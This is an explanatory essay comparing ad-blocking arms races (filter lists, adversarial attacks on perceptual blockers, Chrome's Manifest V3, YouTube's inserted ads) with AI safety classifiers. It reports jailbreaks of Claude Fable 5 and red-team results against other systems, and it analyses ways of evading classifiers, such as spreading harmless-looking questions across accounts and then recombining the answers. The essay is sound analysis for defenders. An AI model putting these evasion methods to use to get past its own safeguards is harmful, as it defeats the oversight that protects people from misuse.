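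The blocker identified all 50 ads in a sample from Facebook, at a time when Adblock Plus could not block ads in the news feed. The researchers also checked 453 frames on 100 news sites by hand and found that 212 contained an ad with the AdChoices icon. The blocker caught 208 of those and wrongly flagged three other frames.

The second test covered only ads that had the icon. In a separate sample of 173 ads from 20 news sites, 107 used AdChoices, four used the label of a company called Outbrain, 25 had a label only in the surrounding page, and 37 had no disclosure. Even a perfect AdChoices detector would have missed 38% of them. Storey and colleagues expected the undisclosed share to fall as the industry matured, but a publisher could evade this kind of blocker by leaving the label off and risking action from a regulator.

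They foresaw other countermeasures, such as changing the width of ads or making the label hard for software to read. They argued that these would have serious drawbacks because a publisher that can't tell who is running a blocker has to impose the change on every visitor. Replacing text with an image of it, for example, makes a page harder to use for blind people who rely on screen readers.

### Changes that people cannot see

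Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied that a publisher can often fool such a blocker without changing anything a reader would notice.

Part of the problem was that the blocker still depended on the page's code. It searched the code for the word "Sponsored", so Facebook scrambled the code that displays the word. Facebook also put hidden copies of the label into ordinary posts, so that blockers would remove those posts too. The blocker also missed AdChoices logos that sites assembled from several images or cut out of a larger one, although both are common ways to build a web page.

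A blocker can avoid these tricks by examining the page as it appears on the screen. Adblock Plus was working on a blocker of this kind called Sentinel, and *Making In-Browser Perceptual Ad Blocking* (2019) describes another that checks each image as the browser draws it. Exact copies of 12 known AdChoices logos matched only eight of the 41 logos in Tramèr and colleagues' sample, so these blockers have to tolerate variation. They therefore rely on image-recognition software, which has a well-known weakness to adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that still make the software give the wrong answer.

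Tramèr and colleagues tried this on seven detectors, including one they built to imitate Sentinel and two from Storey and colleagues' blocker. The attacks succeeded between 95% and 100% of the time against each detector. The same approach worked on sound, where faint noise hid the ads in a podcast from a radio ad blocker.

Their attack on the imitation of Sentinel matters most for judging how much effort evasion takes. They created a single, almost transparent pattern that a publisher could lay over a whole page. The 20-kilobyte file hid every ad from the model in 20 screenshots of sites they had not used to make it. Finding such a pattern takes skill, but any publisher could then copy it, so evasion could become about as easy as changing an address.

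They also used the detector against its user. In one demonstration, a Facebook user posts an altered image that makes the detector mistake another person's post for an ad and block it. Another attack exploited the fact that the blocker followed links marked "Sponsored" to see where they led. In principle, anyone able to post a link could have made other people's browsers visit a page the poster chose. This attack failed on Facebook only because of how the site happens to redirect links.

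Tramèr and colleagues expected publishers to win this contest. Opponents can download the blocker, just as they can a filter list, and take their time preparing attacks, while the blocker has to decide almost instantly. Retraining it also costs much more than making another attack. They contrast this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Software can solve these partly because the designer of a CAPTCHA can't inspect the program that will try to read it. A hosted AI classifier has the same advantage, since attackers can't inspect it either.

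These were laboratory attacks, and most publishers never needed to use them because perceptual blockers never became popular enough. Tramèr and colleagues still considered the idea behind such blockers "sound when instantiated with a robust visual ad detector", in a passage quoted in VICE's *Researchers Defeat Most Powerful Ad Blockers, Declare a ‘New Arms Race’*. The law requires publishers to keep their ads recognisable to people, but the detectors had learned to rely on patterns that people don't see, which publishers were free to change.

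Newer models have reduced this problem but not removed it. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can still give wrong answers after tiny changes to a picture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, propose a separate detector for such pictures. *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026) tests ways for teachers to stop students from photographing homework and giving it to a chatbot. Warping the page or making it look like a bad photocopy lowered even the best models' accuracy, although people could still read it. According to the paper, these distortions will probably stop working as models improve.

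Vision-language models may not be ready to block ads. *XBIDetective* (2025), a study of browser testing, asked one whether web pages contained ads. The model was correct about 90% of the time but detected only 70% of the ads, and a version with extra training often reported ads that weren't there.

### Judging a script by what it does

Other blockers ignore a page's appearance and learn from how it is built. In *AdGraph* (2018), Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues trained a classifier on a graph of which parts of a page created which others, what each part requested and what the page's scripts did. They expected it to resist evasion because a publisher would have to change many things at once. But *A4* (2020) got ads past AdGraph about 60% of the time without visibly changing the page.

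Siby, Iqbal and colleagues found out why in *WebGraph* (2021). They rebuilt AdGraph and saw that it gave the most weight to the length of an address and to whether the address belonged to the site being visited. When they gave ads and trackers random addresses, 8.7% got through. When they also moved the ads and trackers to a subdomain of the site, as publishers already do with CNAME records, 96.6% got through. AdGraph had information that was harder to fake, but it had learned to rely on addresses because they are a very good clue when nobody is trying to evade detection.

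Their own system, WebGraph, leaves out clues that are easy to change. It looks for things most trackers need to do, such as storing an identifier in the browser and passing it to other companies. The same attack worked only 8.3% of the time against WebGraph. However, leaving out the easily changed clues lowered its accuracy from 94.3% to 86.9%. About one in five of the items it flagged was a mistake, compared with one in 13 when the clues were included. The researchers checked its results against filter lists, so some of those mistakes may have been trackers the lists had missed.

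They then tested WebGraph against a stronger attacker, who could query it without limit and add or rearrange parts of the page. On 100 pages, this attacker got an average of 52% of its blocked items through. The effects of each change were hard to control, because adding one element alters the map for everything around it. The attacker got everything through with no side effects on only 13 pages. On nine, the attack did more harm than good, because it caused WebGraph to block things it had previously allowed. The attack took a median of 29 minutes of computing per page. Evasion was no longer nearly effortless, but a publisher might well make that effort to get half of its ads and trackers through.

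WebGraph can also miss trackers that store nothing. It monitors cookies and similar storage, but some trackers instead recognise a browser by its combination of settings and hardware, a technique called fingerprinting. Storing an identifier is therefore only the most common method of tracking, though it had seemed essential.

Ordinary rules can use the same idea to a smaller extent. Böttger and colleagues wrote 181 rules that match combinations of data fields in requests trackers send from a site's own domain. The rules caught 63% of these requests in a test set where EasyList and EasyPrivacy had caught none, and wrongly blocked 3% of other requests. Matching the fields is better than matching the domain because a tracker has to send its data, but the tracker can still rename the fields.

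*SoK*, a review of 59 tracker detectors, also concludes that addresses and other text are easier to disguise than a page's structure and the flow of data through it. It calls the core problem of detecting trackers solved, but most of the detectors had never blocked anything on a live website, and hardly anyone had tested them against trackers that adapt. Filter lists remain dominant because they are simple, fast and easy to inspect. *SoK* suggests using a list first and a learned detector for doubtful cases.

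### Ads made of words

The ad-blocking test closest to AI safety involves ads that a chatbot works into its answers. These ads have no separate address or frame, so a filter can judge them only by their words. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on chatbot answers into which language models had inserted ads. They then had newer models write ads for the same products in four styles, as an advertiser might do to avoid detection. Most detectors did worst on discreet mentions supported by factual reasons.

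| Detector | Ads caught, original style | Ads caught, discreet factual style |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (uses individual words) | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM (small language model, compares pairs of sentences) | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, comparing pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The random forest had learned the vocabulary of one kind of ad, so changing the vocabulary defeated it. The best detector had learned to mark the product, the advertiser and the surrounding sales talk. The advertiser could change its tone but still had to name the product, which may be why this detector's performance barely dropped.

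This is good evidence that a model that interprets text better can resist simple rewording. It is weaker evidence about determined opponents, because the advertisers in the experiment changed their style without checking whether each ad got through. Tramèr and colleagues' detectors also did reasonably well until someone attacked them directly. Heineking and colleagues point out that the word-based detectors that failed are the ones a phone could run most easily.

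### What the evader has to keep

These results suggest that, in general, a filter is robust to the extent that it relies on features the evader must keep. An ad has to be visible to people, a tracker has to recognise them, and a harmful answer has to be useful to the person who asked for it.

The principle can fail if the filter relies on something that only tends to accompany the essential feature, as the image detectors did, or if the feature isn't essential, as with stored identifiers. Both failures are hard to see in an ordinary accuracy test because they appear only when someone has a reason to look for a way around the filter.

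Judging content by its meaning helps AI classifiers withstand simple rewording. Harmful instructions remain just as useful after they are translated or a few words are replaced, so a classifier that recognises their use should still block them. More elaborate disguises can make the model's answer worse, as they did in Anthropic's tests, although this effect weakens as models improve.

A jailbreak also has to look harmless to the classifier and still make sense to the model behind it. Adversarial images exploit the large difference between human vision and image-recognition software, whereas a classifier and the model it guards may both be language models with similar training. That probably leaves an attacker fewer differences to exploit, and a probe on the model's own activity may leave fewer still. An attacker has more to exploit if the model is much more capable than its classifier, and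 the cryptographers' time-lock puzzle is the extreme case.

In other respects, an attacker on an AI system is freer than an advertiser. Ads have to be clear to millions of strangers, and are legally required to be, while a harmful answer needs to be clear to only one person, who may have chosen the disguise and know how to undo it. The answer can therefore be useful to that person without looking harmful to anyone else.

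Splitting a request causes a similar problem. When a site splits a logo into several images, the browser puts them back together, and a blocker can examine the result. Classifiers that read a whole exchange do much the same for a request scattered through one conversation. But someone can also spread harmless-looking questions over several weeks and across different accounts or companies' models, then combine the answers offline, so no single classifier receives the whole harmful request. Because the person has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, this is a bigger weakness against experts than against the novices whom Anthropic's classifiers were mainly designed to stop.

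Judging usefulness doesn't help with dual-use work either, because a working exploit is equally useful to a professional tester and a criminal. Ad blocking in chatbots may have the same problem, because a paid recommendation and a sincere one can use the same words. A filter would need information about who paid for them.

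## Can repairs keep pace with evasion, and at what cost to legitimate users?

None of the filters described so far stops every evasion, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how quickly people can repair them. A repair can also block something legitimate. EasyList's volunteers have been correcting both kinds of error in public for two decades, and Anthropic had to correct both within two months of releasing Claude Fable 5.

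### Nine years of error reports

Alrizah and colleagues collected 23,240 error reports posted on EasyList's forum between November 2009 and December 2018, about seven a day. Of these, 17,968 were about ads the list had missed and 5,272 were about legitimate content it had blocked. The researchers matched 5,284 reports to the edits that resolved them, which let them measure how long the repairs took.

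On average, editors fixed a wrongful block 2.09 days after the report and a missed ad after 6.05 days. The standard deviations were much larger than the averages (5.29 and 15.05 days), so a minority of very slow repairs must have pulled the averages up, and the typical repair was probably quicker. Editors seem to have treated wrongful blocks as more urgent, which makes sense because users can switch off the ad blocker if it breaks a site they need.

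Wrongful blocks usually lasted much longer before anyone reported them. The researchers loaded archived copies of the affected pages and compared what EasyList removed before and after each fix. Of the 570 errors they could recreate, fewer than a quarter were reported in less than four days, and more than half went unreported for over a month. Reports were slowest for sites with too few visitors to appear in the popularity rankings. These figures leave out errors that nobody reported, which may have lasted longer still. Readers can easily see an ad that got through, but may not know that a page is missing a menu.

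The editors were at fault in about 65% of the recreated cases, because they had added a rule that matched something already on the site. In the rest, a site's designers had given new content a name or address that an existing rule matched. On the 500 most popular sites, designers were at fault more often than editors.

Of the faulty rules that blocked requests, 68% matched only a fragment of an address. Broad rules like these, including the long-lived rule for `.com/ads/`, are harder to evade but wrongly block more pages. In 869 cases, editors dealt with a wrongful block by adding an exception, which left the original rule in place and able to keep causing errors on other sites.

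Alrizah and colleagues found 553 cases in which EasyList's editors repaired the list after a site changed the attributes that identified an ad in its page code, with an average delay of 10.3 days. At that speed, a site that changed its attributes every ten days could keep showing ads most of the time. EasyList couldn't follow these changes automatically, so it usually depended on users to report the ads again. The researchers had no data on how long missed ads went unreported. Repairs can be much faster when paid staff watch particular sites, as they did for Adblock Plus' anti-circumvention list.

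Some of the editors' work went into reports they couldn't use. They rejected many reports of missed ads, most often because the user hadn't given enough detail. In about 8% of the rejected reports, adware on the user's computer was inserting the ads, and the filter had not failed. Of all the threads about missed ads, 29% never got a reply.

### The Claude Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model that has fewer safeguards and is limited to a small group of trusted organisations. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Hacker News (2026), an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and got no help with single requests about cyberattacks.

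Soon after the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had bypassed some of the model's refusals but not the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only public information. As with the adware reports, someone first had to determine whether the filter had failed, but here Anthropic was judging its own product.

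A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had far greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says Amazon called administration officials about the findings on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies contacted the government that night or the next morning.

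On Friday, officials failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without providing details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

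The two sides still disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking faulted Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

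Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might have produced something worse if Amazon's researchers had kept going.

Over the next two weeks or so, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong.

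The repair left legitimate users without access to the model for more than two weeks. When access returned, the classifier flagged more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Repairing a classifier from one example

An EasyList editor can close a gap after seeing a single ad by adding a rule with that ad's exact address. The rule blocks almost nothing else, and the editor can delete it if it causes trouble. Because a trained classifier has no single line to edit, the developer has to retrain it, which can change its decisions about requests unrelated to the bypass. This is probably why a repair aimed at one technique interrupted people who were fixing ordinary bugs.

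An attacker could reword the reported prompt, so the developer needs to train the classifier on many varied examples of the same trick. The training data also needs harmless requests that resemble the trick, so that the classifier learns the difference. If Anthropic made the June repair by adding to the classifier's constitution and generating examples from it, one report was enough to begin.

The 99% figure measures success against a technique the developer already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the repair works against related tricks. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of test misleading. FAR.AI's July tests of the repaired Fable 5 are more encouraging, but they also relied on known techniques.

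Repairs may also be too slow. Fable 5 returned 20 days after Amazon's call, while a paid tester took only 30 hours to find the one serious bypass of Anthropic's probe-based classifier system. If attackers found new bypasses of Fable 5 at that rate and every repair took 20 days, Anthropic would always be behind. But the 20 days included negotiations with the government, and training the classifier may have taken only a fraction of that time.

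Anthropic has since set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start introducing temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

Once a repair is ready, the AI company can replace the classifier on its own servers and protect every user of the hosted model at once, without the delay that new ad-blocking rules face.

### How the safety margin buys time

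Anthropic deliberately blocks some computer security requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin makes slow repairs less dangerous. If the classifier started blocking exactly where requests become dangerous, any small mistake would let a dangerous one through. Because of the margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets help only with probably harmless requests, such as finding a flaw that other tools could also find.

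Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. It distinguishes them from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and it has drafted a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks. On this view, the Amazon report was a sign that the margin had worked, because the researchers got through its outer edge without reaching the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous.

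A wide margin protects better against borderline requests and clumsy attacks than against the skilled attackers who find universal jailbreaks. In Anthropic's picture, a minor bypass gets a request only slightly further along the line than it should go. But a good disguise can make a clearly harmful request look clearly harmless, and then widening the margin doesn't help.

Anthropic's margin also blocks harmless requests every day, whether or not anyone is attacking. EasyList's editors did something similar when they blocked every outside script, but only on sites that kept switching advertising domains. Anthropic can't easily limit its margin to attackers because it doesn't know in advance which users they are, so the margin applies to everyone who uses Fable 5.

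### One million exchanges

Suppose users have one million exchanges with a model and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 1,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 998,900 |

Only about 9% of the roughly 1,095 blocks are correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges, a tenth of the rate in the example. Ad blockers have an easier task because ads are so common that most of what a filter list with the same error rates blocked would be ads.

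A repair that caught 99% of the harmful exchanges but doubled the share of harmless ones flagged would stop four more harmful exchanges and interrupt 1,000 more harmless ones. A developer might accept that trade when screening for help with biological weapons but reject it when screening for minor computer crime.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so wrongful ones must have affected a smaller share. But with the example's false-positive rate of 0.1% per exchange, a user would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of 50 exchanges, if errors were independent. A rate that sounds negligible for a single question can therefore regularly disrupt a programmer who works with the model all day.

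The example also shows why a fall in the number of blocks is poor evidence about safety. If the classifier started missing half of the harmful exchanges it used to catch, total blocks would fall by only about 4%. A developer could cut wrongful blocks sharply, lose much of its protection at the same time, and hardly be able to detect that loss from the total.

### Complaints and retuning

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which presumably helps it find misuse that the classifiers missed. When the model returned in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside tester found within a day that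 the model was the same but that a classifier was passing its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's answer was that it had chosen to block too much at first so that it could release the model sooner. It estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It promised to reduce the errors, and since August it has announced large reductions:

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
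|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company achieved the August reduction. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Afterward, users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

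Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design because legitimate research in these fields can resemble weapons work. Makers of live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. More detailed rules can help a classifier separate a patient's question from a researcher's, but they can't reveal the researcher's intentions.

EasyList's volunteers fixed wrongful blocks about three times as fast as missed ads. Anthropic did the reverse: it had a repair for the bypass in place within 20 days but took 59 days from launch to narrow the biology classifier. The comparison is rough, since the biology update was a redesign and most EasyList fixes are a line or two. Still, the different priorities are reasonable because a missed ad is an annoyance, while Anthropic feared that a missed biology request could contribute to a catastrophe.

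Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking, but that the classifier still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from borderline ones.

Part of the improvement may have come from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which may include much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. In its account of the Fable 5 safeguards, Anthropic had said it wanted to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. As other models improve, fewer discoveries meet that description, so a developer can relax its classifier without giving attackers anything new. EasyList's editors can't relax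 their filters in the same way, because they still have to block an ad when it appears on every site.

The September reductions addressed what Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Unlike EasyList, Anthropic has a commercial reason to fix wrongful blocks, since customers may leave, and can count blocks on its own servers without waiting for complaints.

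The safeguards continued to affect work unrelated to security. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference in their scores is a fairly clean measure of this effect. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks. Paddo reports that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

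Rerouting a request also does not guarantee a safe answer. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 got its answer from the weaker fallback model. That is less alarming than a success against Fable itself, because the weaker model has less knowledge that could cause harm. But the fallback model still needs good safeguards of its own.

In Anthropic's early testing across its chat, coding and office products, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests about as often as Fable 5 did after the August update, Fable 5.2 blocks roughly nine biology requests for every 100 that the original classifier would have blocked at launch.

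Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks can't confirm that, for the reason the million exchanges illustrate. A better test is whether skilled attackers now get through in less time. If they don't, Anthropic will have removed most of the wrongful blocks within five months without making evasion easier. EasyList's history gives little reason to expect that, because the broad rules that resisted evasion also caused many of the errors. A classifier might avoid this trade-off because more training can improve its judgement, whereas an editor can only make a pattern broader or narrower.

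The remaining blocks heavily affect a few professions. Fable 5.2 still refuses penetration testing (in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission) and most biology research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that do such work to apply for Mythos. The average rate of wrongful blocks can be low even when nearly all of a virologist's ordinary questions go to a weaker model.

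## Who controls the place where the filter runs?

An accurate, quickly updated filter can still fail if somebody else controls the software it runs in. A browser maker can remove functions that an ad blocker depends on, and a video site can send its ads by a route the blocker can't inspect. The strongest version of this view is that the side that controls the platform wins, however good the other side's rules are. If so, safety classifiers would have an advantage on hosted AI models, where the company owns the servers, and a disadvantage on models that people run on their own machines.

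### Chrome's new rules for extensions

Chrome provides the best evidence for this view. Under Manifest V2, Google's older rules for extensions, ad blockers such as uBlock Origin could make Chrome hold each request until their own code had examined it. That code could apply any test its author could program.

Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2018, took that power away. An extension now has to give Chrome its blocking rules in advance, and Chrome does the matching. The extension can still block anything the rule format can describe, but it can't run its own code to decide what to do with a request. Chrome also shuts down an extension's background program after 30 seconds of inactivity. Makers of ad blockers worried that the program would restart too late and let ads appear briefly on the page.

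Accounts of the new limit on rules differ. *Privacy vs. Profit* gives it as 30,000 per extension and 330,000 across all of a browser's extensions. Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) describes 330,000 fixed rules plus 30,000 that an extension can change while it runs. Even a limit of 30,000 is less severe than it looks next to EasyList's 70,000 or more rules, because many of those hide parts of a page and don't count toward the limit, and Snyder and colleagues' experimental blocker did nearly all its blocking with 3,259 rules.

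Slower updates may do more damage. AdGuard's *YouTube finds a brand new way to bother users of ad blockers* says that new filters may have to wait for a review of the whole extension. Google runs that review, so it can delay updates to software that removes its own ads. Adblock Plus' staff used to change their anti-circumvention list every few hours, and even a day's wait would matter on the sites it covers. Adblock Plus has since found a way to send users only the changes to its lists, which should reduce the problem.

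Google says it made the change for security. An extension that can read every request can also steal passwords. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* describes how a group hijacked a popular extension for saving images and used it to steal sales commissions for months before anyone noticed. AdGuard, which had to rebuild its product, concedes that malicious extensions can now do less harm.

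Google phased out Manifest V2 extensions gradually, according to its *Manifest V2 support timeline*. It switched them off by default in March 2025 and stopped letting users turn them back on that July. People who knew about a hidden setting could keep them until Chrome 150, due on 30 June 2026. At the end of August, Google removed the last V2 extensions from its store. The final stable release of uBlock Origin for Chrome was version 1.74, according to Keverenge's *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls* (2026).

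The Next Web estimated that uBlock Origin had 40 million users on Chrome. It stopped running there even though nobody had beaten its filters, and its volunteers could not have prevented that by writing new rules.

### Ordinary ads stayed blocked

If control of the browser decided the race, the blockers that remain in Chrome should have become worse at blocking. *Privacy vs. Profit* tested this on popular websites that sell ads through a common auction system. The researchers ran ten copies of Chrome side by side. One had no blocker, eight each had either the V2 or the V3 version of one of four well-known blockers, and the last had all four V3 versions together.

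Each copy opened a site's home page, accepted cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled down while other extensions counted ads and trackers. The researchers subtracted each count from the count without a blocker to find how many the blocker had stopped. They did this five times, starting in May 2025, and got complete results for 924 sites.

The V2 blockers stopped an average of 1.46 ads per site and the V3 blockers 1.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The V3 blockers stopped more trackers, 16.27 per site compared with 14.49 for the V2 blockers.

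| Blocker | Change in ads blocked per site, V2 to V3 | Change in trackers blocked per site, V2 to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | −0.15 (not significant) | +1.91 |
| AdGuard | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Stands | 0.00 | +5.19 |
| uBlock Origin (V3 version: uBlock Origin Lite) | 0.00 | +0.06 |

The last row matters most, because uBlock Origin's users are the ones who lost their blocker. Anyone who moved to the Lite version would have had about the same protection on these sites. The main visible difference was cosmetic, as two people comparing screenshots found that V3 blockers left empty boxes in about a fifth of cases and V2 blockers left none.

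The paper lists blocker versions from August 2024 or earlier, and the V3 version of Stands dates from April 2023. If the researchers tested those versions without updating them, rules many months old worked as well as lists that V2 blockers could refresh at any time. That would fit Snyder and colleagues' evidence that a small group of old rules does much of the blocking.

The study is much weaker evidence about sites that try to stop ad blockers, because the researchers excluded them. Those are the sites where a blocker most needs fast updates and code of its own. The researchers also counted only display ads, so they would have missed a loss of protection against video ads. They used default settings, although uBlock Origin's most devoted users chose it partly for its advanced settings. On more than half of the sites, the blockers removed fewer than one ad on average, which left little room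 for a difference to appear.

Still, The Next Web's prediction that Chrome users would see more ads doesn't seem to hold for ordinary websites. Google restricted how blockers work rather than banning them, then raised some of the limits after blocker developers complained. A ban would presumably have been more effective, but users can switch browsers for free. Firefox still runs the original uBlock Origin, and Brave has its own blocker that doesn't depend on Chrome's extension rules.

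### Ads inside the video

Google has more control over YouTube, where it runs both the servers and the player. A web page normally fetches video ads separately from the video, so a blocker can stop the ad request and allow the video request. AdGuard's *New YouTube ad strategy* explains how server-side ad insertion removes that separation. YouTube's server joins the ad to the video and sends both as one stream, so a rule that blocked the stream would block the video too.

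In June 2024, the makers of SponsorBlock noticed YouTube testing the insertion of ads into videos on its own servers. SponsorBlock is a browser extension that uses times submitted by viewers to skip the parts of a video where the creator promotes a sponsor. If a promotion runs from 2:00 to 2:45 and YouTube inserts a 30-second ad before it, the promotion starts at 2:30 instead, and the extension skips the wrong part. When Gizmodo asked whether YouTube was inserting ads this way, Google replied that it was improving "performance and reliability" and that people with ad blockers might have a worse experience.

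A blocker might still be able to find the ad after the streams are joined, because the player still needs information about when an ad is on, so that it can label the ad and link to the advertiser. AdGuard says YouTube packages this information with the video, which makes it hard to remove, and that browser extensions have fewer ways to respond than desktop programs. AdGuard had no complete solution at the time. But the method probably also makes more work for Google's servers, which have to put together different streams for different viewers.

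Browser makers have responded by building ad blocking into their browsers. On 9 July 2026, DuckDuckGo, best known for its search engine, began blocking ads on Google's YouTube by default in its browser for iPhone, Windows and Mac. Brave and Opera already had similar features, according to MacRumors' *DuckDuckGo Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads on iPhone and Mac* (2026). DuckDuckGo uses filter lists from uBlock Origin, with some rules of its own. It began blocking the ads about a week after Google's Chrome was due to lose its last hidden setting for uBlock Origin.

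DuckDuckGo says it blocks "most video ads", but nobody seems to have tested this independently, and the company doesn't mention ads joined to the video. Ordinary filter lists would probably catch far fewer ads if YouTube were joining most of them to its videos on the web, so the method may still be uncommon there. Google hasn't published how often it joins ads to videos. Hawkins (2026), in *DuckDuckGo Will Now Block YouTube Ads By Default*, warns that YouTube could cancel the benefit at any time by making a change.

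DuckDuckGo's browser filter doesn't work in the YouTube app. On a phone, a link to a video may open the app automatically, and then the filter never runs. Google controls everything from its server to the app, so the quality of DuckDuckGo's lists makes no difference. The app is the clearest case in ad blocking for the view that control of the platform decides the outcome.

### A browser maker that blocks ads itself

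Apple has used its control of Safari against advertising companies. In October 2026, Rowena Lam of IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, wrote that the browser had begun blocking requests to a list of advertising domains. Apple doesn't publish the list, Lam wrote, and the companies on it have no apparent way to appeal. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab says Apple can block ad vendors remotely*, found that some of Lam's claims went beyond the evidence. A bug report from The Trade Desk, an advertising company, documents the block on iPhones and iPads, but nobody has confirmed that it affects Macs or that Apple can already add domains remotely. Apple has not commented.

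A separate review of Safari's code found a check that would be harder to evade. According to PPC Land, an online marketing news site, the browser can look at the IP address of the server a request is going to and cut the connection. An advertising company can't escape this by registering a new domain or disguising its name with a CNAME record, since neither changes the server. A Chrome extension would have trouble doing the same because it has only the information Chrome provides.

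Lam advised publishers to stop running advertising systems in the reader's browser and move them to servers that the publishers control. Apple can't inspect what happens there, because even a platform owner controls only its own platform. If publishers follow this advice, Apple's block will have raised their costs and stopped some tracking, but the rest of the tracking will have moved to where Apple can't block it.

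### Full control in hosted AI

A company that hosts an AI model has about as much control over it as Google has over the YouTube app. Google uses that control to keep ad blockers out of the app, while the AI company uses it to run a safety filter that users can't remove.

Controlling the servers a classifier runs on doesn't guarantee that it will withstand attack. The UK AI Security Institute's experts broke every system they tested, one in 10 minutes and another in more than seven hours. Control can't explain that difference, because both developers could filter whatever passed through their systems. The difference was in how well their defences recognised an attack.

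A provider that hosts an AI model can therefore ensure that its classifier examines each exchange, but whether the classifier judges the exchange correctly depends on how good it is. The classifier's quality is irrelevant only when the exchange takes place on a system the provider doesn't control.

### Other models and looser settings

The simplest alternative is another company's model. FAR.AI got past Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58, so someone whose task Grok could handle would have no reason to spend thousands of dollars attacking a stronger model. A defence that is expensive to break therefore protects mainly against misuse that needs the stronger model, much as Chrome's restrictions affect only people who stay with Chrome.

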